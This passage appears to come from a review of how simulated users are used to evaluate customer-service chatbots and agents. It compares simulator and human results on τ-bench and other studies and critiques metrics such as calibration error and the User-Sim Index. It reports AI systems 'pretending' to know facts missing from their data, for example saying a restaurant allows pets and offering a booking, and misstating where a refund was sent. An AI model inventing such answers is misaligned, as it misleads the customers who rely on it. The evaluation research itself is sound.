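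With closed goals, 24 of 50 conversations ended without trouble. With open goals, only 4 of 49 did (a technical problem prevented one more conversation). In the rest, participants reported a problem or gave up. The difference between closed and open goals remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.002). Even when users asked only for things the system supported, more than half of the conversations went badly.

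Much of the difference came from what the researchers call pretending, in which the system acts as if it can answer a question or fulfil a request when it cannot. One participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly. GALAXY replied that it was and offered to book a table, although its database contained nothing about pets. Pretending occurred in 2.4 percent of the system's turns with closed goals and 23.6 percent with open goals. Irrelevant replies also rose, from 14.6 to 23.4 percent, while most other errors changed little.

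Participants did not complain about the system pretending to know answers, presumably because they could not check them. Some conversations that ended without trouble may therefore have contained false information. A parent who is told there is room for a pram will be satisfied until she arrives, so a success rate based on users' judgements at the end of the chat would be too high.

The researchers deliberately gave every open-goal participant requests that would cause difficulty, so the 8 percent figure does not predict the result for real users. If a share q of real conversations contained such requests, about 48 − 40q percent would end without trouble, or 38 percent if q is one quarter. The participants were also mostly highly educated and pursued assigned goals, so real customers might persist longer or give up sooner.

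GALAXY is also a small, old model. Kim, Shin and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the conversations in which GALAXY had gone wrong, and it avoided most of the errors. In one, it correctly explained that it had no information about a hotel's cancellation policy. But it also told the user that Wagamama does not allow pets, which it had no way of knowing. The researchers partly blame the system's design, which made the model choose from a fixed list of actions, such as recommending a place or offering a booking. The list did not include admitting that it could not check.

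### What a simulator can include

Kim, Shin and colleagues describe open goals as vague, but most of the requests on their list are quite specific, such as gluten-free food or a hotel gym. Their study therefore gives more evidence about facts missing from the database than about vague goals. A simulator needs different additions to cover missing facts, vague goals, and requests for actions that the system cannot perform.

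| Difficulty | Example | Can a simulator include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "Can we bring a pram?" | Yes, if the designers decide what the system should do when it cannot find the answer |
| Unsupported request | "Can you ask them to turn the music down?" | Yes, if the designers think of it and define an acceptable refusal or handover |
| Vague goal | "Somewhere nice for lunch with a baby" | Partly, if the simulated user has a definite preference and reveals it when asked |

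Missing facts are the easiest to add to a benchmark, since a designer can remove a field from the database or have the user ask about something that was never in it. Scoring the response is harder. An agent that invents a restaurant's policy on prams and an agent that offers to phone the restaurant both leave the database unchanged, so they get the same score if only its final state is checked.

Conditional instructions for the simulated user could solve this. In one banking task, for example, the customer waits until the agent has frozen all three cards before revealing that the lost card was in a jacket pocket. A simulated parent could book a table if the agent says that prams are welcome, and wait if the agent says it doesn't know. If no document mentions prams, a booking in the final database would show that the agent invented its answer. Current tests rarely check whether an agent invents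 information that the documents do not contain. Only two of the 97 banking tasks do so.

Unsupported requests work much the same way, except that the correct outcome is usually a refusal or a transfer to a staff member. The agent must also not claim to have done something it cannot do.

A simulator can only partly reproduce vague goals. One simulated banking customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without saying what type of account. Many agents assumed that the customer meant credit cards, and unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searches together accounted for about 23 percent of failures. The simulated customer can supply the missing detail when asked, as long as it does not volunteer it too early. But a real parent choosing a restaurant may not have decided what she wants, and may discover during the conversation that she cares more about a short walk than about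 quiet. A simulation lacks this uncertainty if its designer fixes the correct restaurant in advance.

Designers can ask a language model to suggest more requests, as Kim, Shin and colleagues did, but there will always be some that nobody listed. Experiments by Kim, Eric and colleagues in 2020 give some idea of how much the list matters. A classifier trained on labelled examples of questions outside the MultiWOZ database identified them with 99.8 percent accuracy. A second detector, trained only on ordinary MultiWOZ requests, flagged anything unusual. It caught 58 percent of the outside questions, and only 39 percent of the messages it flagged were outside the database.

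## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

Designers can test a simulator directly by giving its instructions to people. If the task, the system and the scoring rule stay the same, any difference too large to be chance must come from who plays the customer. Such comparisons were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Two appeared early in 2026, both based on τ-bench, which suits the purpose because its simulated customers work from short written instructions that a person can also follow.

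### 451 people in the customer's role

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Each participant read a task's instructions, chatted with a GPT-5.2 agent, typed a stop command when the conversation seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

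The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain this 14-point gap, although it is the largest gap among many simulators.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or behave more like humans, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions. A simulator could therefore produce a misleading match with the human success rate by making some tasks too easy and causing the agent to fail at others.

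The agent's 63.6 percent success rate with people depends on which conversations the researchers kept. They used GPT-5 to reject conversations in which a participant had ignored the instructions, made up facts or answered the survey carelessly. One of the researchers checked this filter on 51 conversations and would have kept 40 of them, including 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted and 6 that it rejected. The rejected participants were probably more confused or careless than the rest. If so, the agent's success rate with all participants would be lower, and the simulators would overstate it by more.

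### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare behaviour on four dimensions. Communication style includes length and politeness. Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. The table gives some of the largest differences they report.

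| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
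| Clarification | Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Error reaction | Turns that try something else, such as "instead" or "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only a name and postcode. The agent couldn't verify them, so the participant tried a username, and later wasn't sure which order the purifier belonged to. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

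The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents by supplying information early and cooperating when things go wrong. The purifier conversations fit this explanation, but politeness on its own may make little difference to whether a return goes through. The measures are also crude because they rely on word lists and text patterns. Those for error reaction count a word like "instead" even when the agent has made no error.

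In a study that appeared two months earlier, Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in politeness. GPT-4o, playing the customer, used polite expressions in 39.2 percent of its turns, compared with 19.9 percent for people. It also asked questions more often, in 18.8 percent of turns compared with 9.8 percent for people. Average turn length was about the same, at 13.4 words for the simulator and between 11 and 15 for the different groups of people.

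### Calibration error

Both studies calculate calibration error, the average gap between simulated and human success rates across groups of tasks sorted by difficulty, as

E = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated users in group i, hᵢ is its success rate with people, and wᵢ is the group's share of the tasks or of the human conversations.

Suppose 60 percent of conversations are about easy tasks and 40 percent about hard ones. With simulated customers, an agent completes 90 percent of the easy tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones. With people, it completes 70 and 40 percent. The overall rate is 58 percent in both cases (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40), so a developer who looked only at that rate would think the simulator was perfect. But the calibration error is 24 points (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30).

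The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so random variation adds to the error instead of cancelling out. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their groups of participants with one another, the calibration error was 8.1 points, even though people played the customers every time. With 33 tasks in each of five difficulty groups and one conversation per task, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 9 points between two sets of people with the same underlying success rate of 64 percent. Most of the 31 simulators had errors between 8 and 14 points, so much of the error for the better ones could be noise.

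### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine behaviour, success rates and survey answers into a single score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each behavioural measure, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7, for short turns, and about 48 for polite ones. The average over the measures in each dimension gives four scores, D₁ to D₄. The index is then

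USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − E) + 100(1 − A)] / 6,

where E is the calibration error as a fraction and A is the average difference between the simulator's survey ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, with

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with each other. More capable models were not reliably better stand-ins for people. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

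The Dice coefficient depends on ratios, so rare behaviour strongly affects it. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8 percent of turns and the simulator in none. The simulator therefore scored 0 points, while GPT-4o scored 7 points for short turns despite a difference of 28 percentage points.

A high index is also weak evidence that an agent's success rate will carry over to people. GPT-5.1 has the fourth-highest index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest index, 60.3, but the smallest calibration error, 8.1 points, which equals the error between groups of people.

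Across all 31 simulators, those that behave most like people do not reliably have the smallest calibration errors. A new calculation from the published scores, using each simulator's average of D₁ to D₄, gives a Spearman's rank correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks) of only about 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The "easy mode" explanation may still be right, since noise in the calibration errors would hide a moderate relationship, but the index's behavioural scores do not identify the simulators whose results can be trusted.

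Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a related weakness when they applied the behavioural part of the index to normal simulated users and to ones deliberately spoiled by instructions to approve broken work. The index scored a normal set of conversations above a spoiled one 55 percent of the time, even when every conversation in the second set was spoiled. Guessing would be right half the time. However, their conversations were about building websites, games and documents, and the index's word patterns, which were chosen for customer service, may work less well there.

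### When customers and the official score disagree

So far, success has meant passing τ-bench's scoring program, which mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and the answers had little relation to the official results. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33 percent of the officially passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

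The totals conceal this almost completely. With 63.6 percent of conversations passing officially, the share that participants judged successful works out to

0.636 × 67 + 0.364 × 70.6 ≈ 68 percent.

The two success rates differ by less than 5 points, but the program and the participants disagreed on roughly 47 percent of the conversations (0.636 × 33 + 0.364 × 70.6).

When the participants and the program disagree, either can be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so if the agent says it has sent a refund to PayPal but sends it to a credit card, the customer will leave satisfied and the program will correctly record a failure. The program can also be wrong, since this version of τ-bench has some faulty tasks.

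Correct refusals may also account for some of the conversations that passed officially but that participants called unsuccessful. In some tasks, the company's policy forbids what the customer wants, and the agent should explain this and do nothing. Participants could report that the agent had failed "due to a policy issue" that it had clearly explained, and 81 percent of the conversations they reported this way passed officially. A company might count such refusals as successes even though the customer didn't get what they wanted.

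The official score was also almost unrelated to how people felt about the conversation. They gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness, willingness to use the agent again and the other survey items whether the conversation had passed or failed. A developer who uses this score to choose between agents may therefore not pick the one customers prefer.

Asking the simulated customer for its opinion can't replace surveying people. The researchers had GPT-5.1 answer the survey about the same conversations that people had rated. On average, its ratings were 1.11 steps higher than people's on a three-step scale of how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale of willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's.

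### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 τ-bench retail tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The researchers removed names and personality hints, such as "you are detail-oriented", from the instructions for both people and simulators so that neither would act out a character.

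Before involving any people, the researchers tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept the agent the same, changed only the model that played the customer, and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
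| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The difference of nearly 9 points between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, but the researchers note that it may also have been trained on the public τ-bench tasks. Whatever the cause, if one company reports 68 percent with GPT-4o as the customer and another reports 75 percent with Sonnet 4.5, their agents could be equally good.

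The success rate of 45.2 percent and the calibration error of 15.1 points mentioned earlier are for participants in the United States. The researchers read a sample of 45 failed conversations with people and another of 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. Some of these mistakes may have happened because participants were playing a role, since people are less likely to forget their own requests than ones on a sheet of instructions.

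### Does simulation underrate agents on hard tasks?

The agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations with people in the United States on the three tasks that it never completed with a simulated customer. On the three tasks that it completed 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underrates agents on hard tasks and overrates them on moderately difficult ones, a conclusion they also state in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

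The conclusion about hard tasks is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each retail task five times in simulation, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and took three from each of the six levels between 0 and 5. If an agent succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time in the long run, the chance that it fails all five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The task then counts as having 0 percent success, even though later attempts will still succeed about one time in five, whether a simulator or a person plays the customer. Luck can only lower a task's score to this level, so later results will tend to be higher.

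Running the simulations again on the chosen tasks would remove the problem, but the January 2026 paper does not describe any such runs. Three tasks were chosen at each simulated success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, which gives an average of 50 percent. The paper's overall simulated success rate is exactly 50.0 percent, so the simulated scores evidently came from the same runs that were used to sort the tasks.

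The size of the effect depends on how long-run success rates are spread across tasks. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a task with k successes in five attempts has an expected long-run rate of

(k + 1) / 7,

which is about 14 percent for a task with no successes. A spread fitted to GPT-4o's original τ-bench results, which include more tasks that it nearly always completes, gives 13 percent. Selection alone would therefore explain a little less than half of the 30.8-point gap. The remaining 17 points or so amount to about two standard errors, because with only three tasks at this level, one or two unusual ones can shift the average a lot. Simulation may well underrate agents on hard tasks, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

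Selection hardly affects the 60 percent level, where the expected long-run rate is between 57 and 60 percent. The lower success with people at that level needs another explanation, although that result is also based on only three tasks.

The same problem inflates the calibration error. Even if simulated users behaved exactly like people, the six levels would differ from their long-run rates by 14, 9, 3, 3, 9 and 14 points under an even spread, an average of about 9. Under the fitted spread, the average would be about 7. Around half of the 15.1-point error could therefore come from using the same runs twice.

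Another result in the paper shows how unstable the difficulty levels are. When the researchers reran the 18 tasks with a simulator instructed to be less polite, 11 moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the simulator's behaviour, but under an even spread, about 11 tasks would change level in a second set of five runs even with the same simulator.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoid most of this problem by sorting tasks according to the agent's average success across all 31 simulators. Each average covers many runs, so luck affects a task's level much less.

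### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues' study includes people who speak different kinds of English, unlike the perturbation tests described earlier. In the United States, they recruited White participants who said they mostly speak Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated score is 50 percent for every group.

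| Participants | Age | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| | All | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| | All | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
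| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for the comparison group (p < 0.001). The gap grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

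The study doesn't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the researchers selected participants by race and self-reported dialect together and did not measure how much dialect appeared in the messages. On the features they measured, the two groups wrote almost alike, with 12.6 and 12.4 words per turn and polite expressions in 19.1 and 19.7 percent of turns. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 25.2 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0 percent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

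The difference in calibration error between the groups is less informative than it seems. Calibration error averages the size of the gap at each difficulty level, so it can't be smaller than the gap between the overall averages. A group with 39.4 percent success must therefore have an error of at least about 10.6 points against a simulated score of 50. Speakers of Standard American English have an error of 11.7 points even though their overall success rate is almost exactly the simulated one.

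A single simulated score of 50 percent would be accurate on average for one group of American customers and more than 10 points too high for another. A developer could not detect this from the simulated conversations.

### Medical advice and exam questions

Simulated users can differ more from people when the user has to work out what is relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they liked. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the other group.

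Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases. This was closer to the human result than testing the model alone, but still at least 26 points too high, nearly twice the largest gap in the customer service study. A τ-bench customer mostly needs to pass on facts from a sheet of instructions, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then recognise good advice in the reply. People often failed at one or the other.

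*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) makes a similar comparison with multiple-choice exam questions. People discussed 396 questions with one of two language models before answering. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict how well people did with its help. The researchers also trained a simulator on some of the human conversations, which raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on new questions by more than 0.20. Without that training, the simulator evidently missed much of what makes a question hard for a person with an assistant.

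### Do agents keep their order?

Neither of the τ-bench studies can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, since each tested only one agent with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with an agent that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with five simulators and no people. The simulators ranked in nearly the same order as before on the User-Sim Index, with one of the ten pairs reversed, but this doesn't show whether they would rank agents correctly.

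*SimulatorArena* has human ratings for nine assistants. The researchers paid 107 crowd workers to get help with a maths problem or a document and to rate the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the part of each worker with the same assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the result. The researchers tried eleven versions of the simulated user, most with a profile of how the real worker had written and behaved.

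All eleven versions ranked the assistants much as people did on maths, with Spearman correlations between 0.85 and 0.97, but on documents the correlations were only between 0.17 and 0.47. The paper's headline figure of about 0.7 for both tasks does not show this difference. It comes from dividing each assistant's conversations into three groups by difficulty or document type.

The assistants differed much more in quality at maths than at documents. People's average ratings for maths ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. For documents, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, while two versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model were clearly worse. People could hardly separate the top seven. When two workers used the same assistant for a document on the same topic, their ratings differed by more than a point 42 percent of the time. A low rank correlation for documents is therefore weak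 evidence against the simulator, because another set of workers might also have ranked the assistants differently.

On the same document ratings, the simulator with the full profile has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.37. As in the machine translation example, a few poor systems can produce a high Pearson correlation. The simulator can identify the two weak assistants but not the best of the other seven.

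The strong result for maths also needs qualifying. Workers picked their own problems, so the assistants did not all get the same ones. Each simulated user worked on the same problem as the person it replaced, so an assistant with easier problems would get higher ratings in both settings, making the rankings agree more than they should. The profiles could have a similar effect, since a worker who complained a lot because the assistant was bad may become a simulated user who complains by nature. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this kind of profile and found that it made simulated rankings less accurate when it was used with a different agent. But profiles can't explain the whole result, because the simplest simulator had none and still reached 0.90.

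The maths ranking also reflects how people felt about the help they received, not whether it worked. Workers using Phi-3 medium solved 79 percent of their problems, the highest share for any assistant, but gave it the second-lowest rating. Across the nine assistants, the rank correlation between ratings and the share of problems solved is only about 0.3. The shares are imprecise because each assistant had at most 50 conversations, but a simulator that predicts ratings well may still be a poor guide to which assistant helps people get the right answer.

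Only the comparison of nine agents by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, described earlier, involved people doing their own work. Its human ranking came from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The simulators replayed a separate set of 351 sessions, so the simulated and human rankings differ in tasks as well as users.

The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions. It counted acceptances and endings in an agent's favour and corrections and rejections against it:

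satisfaction = accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected,

divided by the number of reactions. A user who quits in frustration without a word therefore improves the agent's score just as much as one who leaves with a finished app. If real users often quit that way, the human ranking that the simulators are supposed to match is itself partly wrong.

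## Making simulated users behave more like people

Simulated customers are more polite than real ones and volunteer details sooner. Researchers have tried to correct this in several ways. Some write difficult behaviour into the simulator, some copy the habits of real users, and others train models to write users' messages instead of assistants' replies. But making a simulator more like people does not necessarily make it better at predicting how a system will perform with real users.

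### Resemblance and prediction

Behavioural fidelity is how closely a simulated user's behaviour matches that of real users. Predictive value is how well results with the simulator forecast results with people.

One view is that a simulator only needs to predict how systems will perform with real users, because developers run simulations to learn about the system, not its users. An unrealistic simulator can still rank systems correctly. Earlier results give this view some support. Among the simulators that ranked nine agents, the most realistic was not the most accurate, and among the 31 simulated τ-bench customers, behavioural scores barely correlated with calibration error.

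The argument for making simulated users resemble people is that if a simulator predicts an agent's success rate correctly for the wrong reasons, it can miss later improvements. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of its tasks both with people and with simulated customers. The simulated customers make some tasks easier by giving every detail at once and others impossible by forgetting part of the request. The developer teaches the agent to ask better questions, which raises its success rate with people to 68 percent. The simulated rate stays at 60 percent because most simulated customers had already given the details and the rest never mention the missing item.

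Researchers can only check a simulator's predictions on systems that people have already used, while developers need predictions about new ones. If simulated customers act like real ones, there is at least some reason to expect the predictions to hold for new systems. Failures found in simulation will also carry over to real conversations only if simulated customers run into the same problems as real ones.

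A simulator needs to resemble people in the ways that affect the system's results. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) distinguishes what users do, what they bring to the conversation (such as emotions and knowledge), and how they write. These test, respectively, a chatbot's strategy, its adaptation to the user, and its understanding of language. A developer testing whether an agent asks the right questions therefore needs simulated users who disclose information realistically, while realistic spelling matters less.

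Zhou, Hsu and colleagues measure disclosure by tracing each piece of information in a conversation to the user or the agent. If users supply a share u of the pieces, the odds ratio between simulated and real users is

OR = [u_sim / (1 − u_sim)] / [u_real / (1 − u_real)].

If real users supply 40 percent of the information and simulated ones 60 percent, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.67, or 2.25. A simulator that supplies too much may make the task easier by giving the agent a diagnosis or decision it should have worked out itself. The researchers' score therefore falls whether the simulated share is too high or too low.

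They also compare how often users take each kind of action, a:

S = 100 Σ min(p_a^sim, p_a^real).

Suppose real users accept 70 percent of an agent's results and reject 30 percent, while simulated users accept 90 percent and reject 10 percent. The score is 70 + 10 = 80.

Simulated users can match the average of a population without reproducing its variety. If half of all customers write two words at a time and the other half write 24, a simulator that always writes 13 has the right average but doesn't write like any of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole distributions instead. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, a program converts the descriptions to numbers and sorts them into types, and the researchers compare how common each type is among real and simulated users. The method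 largely ignores surface features of the text, so it would be a poor way to check whether a simulator makes realistic typing errors.

### Writing difficult behaviour into the simulator

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated customers four kinds of difficult behaviour, based on marketing research and records of people using chatbots. A customer might ask for a service the agent cannot provide, chat about unrelated subjects, lose patience, or send incomplete messages such as "Book train, 2".

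Separate components produce each behaviour, so the language model does not have to improvise it.

- For unsupported requests, a model reads the customer's goal and adds three wishes that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no option for seats.
- For small talk, a model writes remarks that suit a randomly chosen persona. If the agent ignores them, the customer complains.
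- Anger becomes possible when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the necessary information and still hasn't finished. The chance of an outburst rises each time this happens, and after the first one the customer stays cynical.
- For incomplete messages, a program either rewrites a message in the style of short ones from real chats or cuts it off at a random point.

The simulator also tracks what the customer has told the agent. If a message breaks off, the missing part counts as unsent and the customer supplies it later. Conversations in which the customer never gave some essential information fail a final check, and the researchers rerun them, so an agent can't fail because the customer forgot to say what they wanted.

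Success rates fell on both MultiWOZ bookings and τ-bench tasks. Unsupported requests and incomplete messages led agents to use their tools poorly, while small talk and impatience made it harder for them to manage the conversation.

A developer can use these results to see what kind of customer an agent can't handle, but not to predict its success rate, because the researchers chose how often each behaviour occurs. The safeguards also remove some realistic problems. People in the τ-bench studies sometimes carried out only part of their instructions, and the rerun rule excludes such conversations. Shim and colleagues also left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the right outcome is to transfer the customer to a member of staff, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily. A company would probably want to know about that tendency before releasing an agent.

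### Copying the habits of real users

Most of the simulators in *SimulatorArena* imitated particular people instead of inventing behaviour. Its maths ranking was already close to people's without user profiles, so adding profiles could improve it only a little.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) took 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions with examples from that user's messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, with the example "the most the most famous food". The examples show the simulator how far to take each habit, since instructions alone can produce a caricature.

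To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the user's problem from each of 600 real conversations. They removed any examples that came from the conversation they were testing. A simulated user then took the problem to a GPT-4o assistant, with or without the real user's profile. A GPT-4o judge compared the simulated conversation with the real one and decided whether the two users matched in five respects.

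| What the judge compared | Matches without a profile (%) | Matches with a profile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Writing style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Sharing information and asking questions | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Pace and order of the conversation | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

The average understates the change because technical knowledge matched almost every time even without a profile. On the other four comparisons, profiles raised the match rate from about 7 percent to 33 percent. Profiles make simulated users more like the people they imitate, but about two thirds of these comparisons still failed.

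Writing style was the hardest to reproduce, and real examples seem to help. In the travel conversations, 41 percent of users had only one conversation on record, so the researchers had to remove all examples for those users, and style matched in 17 percent of cases. In the business conversations, 24 percent of users had only one conversation, and style matched in 30 percent of cases. Profiles can mislead because they describe a person's average behaviour. In conversations about technology, they lowered the match rate for technical knowledge from 99 to 89 percent, because some simulated users sounded more expert than the real person had in that conversation.

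GPT-4o wrote the profiles, generated both sides of the conversation and judged the result, so the match rate may partly reflect which features of writing this one model is sensitive to. WildChat users are also mostly young, and they were asking a chatbot for help rather than making a customer service request, such as returning a pair of shoes.

CUE, the method that Kantharuban and Mueller compared with RealUserSim, creates its profiles with a trained model. The model compresses a conversation into a short numerical description, then turns that description into instructions for the simulator. CUE can therefore create new users by generating new descriptions, whereas RealUserSim can only reuse people who appear in the records.

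### Training models to write the user's side

Some of the most capable chat models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, get low behavioural scores when they play customers. *OdysSim* (2026) suggests this may be because companies train chat models to be helpful and agreeable. An alternative is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations, so that it learns to ask for help instead of giving it.

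UserLM-8B is a model of this kind. In its developers' tests, it wrote more varied messages than chat models playing users, spread its requests over more turns and was better at ending a conversation. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ranked it third among 31 simulators for its reactions to errors but second to last for how it revealed information. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, which combines behaviour, calibration and survey answers, compared with 76.0 for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.1.

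Newer models do better. *OdysSim* reports that its simulator, OSIM-8B, scores 93.2 for reactions to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for groups of people compared with one another. But DeepSeek-V3.1 has a slightly higher overall index because of its scores for calibration and survey answers.

*MIMESIS* (2026) leaves the survey part out of the index and reports scores of 80.4 for OSIM-8B, 80.2 for its own MIMESIS-9B and 76.7 for GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Without the survey part, the scores that Zhou, Sun and colleagues published work out to 76.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 91.7 for people. If the two studies ran the test in the same way, the best trained simulators have closed about a quarter of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Leaving out the survey removes one of DeepSeek-V3.1's advantages over OSIM-8B, so scores from the two versions of the index are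 not directly comparable.

Since all these scores are based on people's conversations with one agent, they don't show whether the new simulators would rank agents more accurately than the old ones.

### A harder customer may not be a more realistic one

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried prompting simulated customers to be less cooperative, using GPT-5-mini on 50 τ-bench tasks. Drawing on what they had learned from the human participants, they instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

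| Measure | People (%) | Standard prompt (%) | New prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite word | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Turns that ask for clarification | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns that try something else | 12 | 8 | 6 |

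The simulator became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do, used even more dashes, and used emotional language less often despite the instruction to show frustration. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Nearly all of the fall in the index comes from calibration and from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. That score averages three measures, which are emotional words, accusations and changes of approach. The published rates for the other two imply that the score for accusations fell from roughly 40 to 14. Without the accusation rates, we can't tell whether the simulator ended up making too many accusations or too few.

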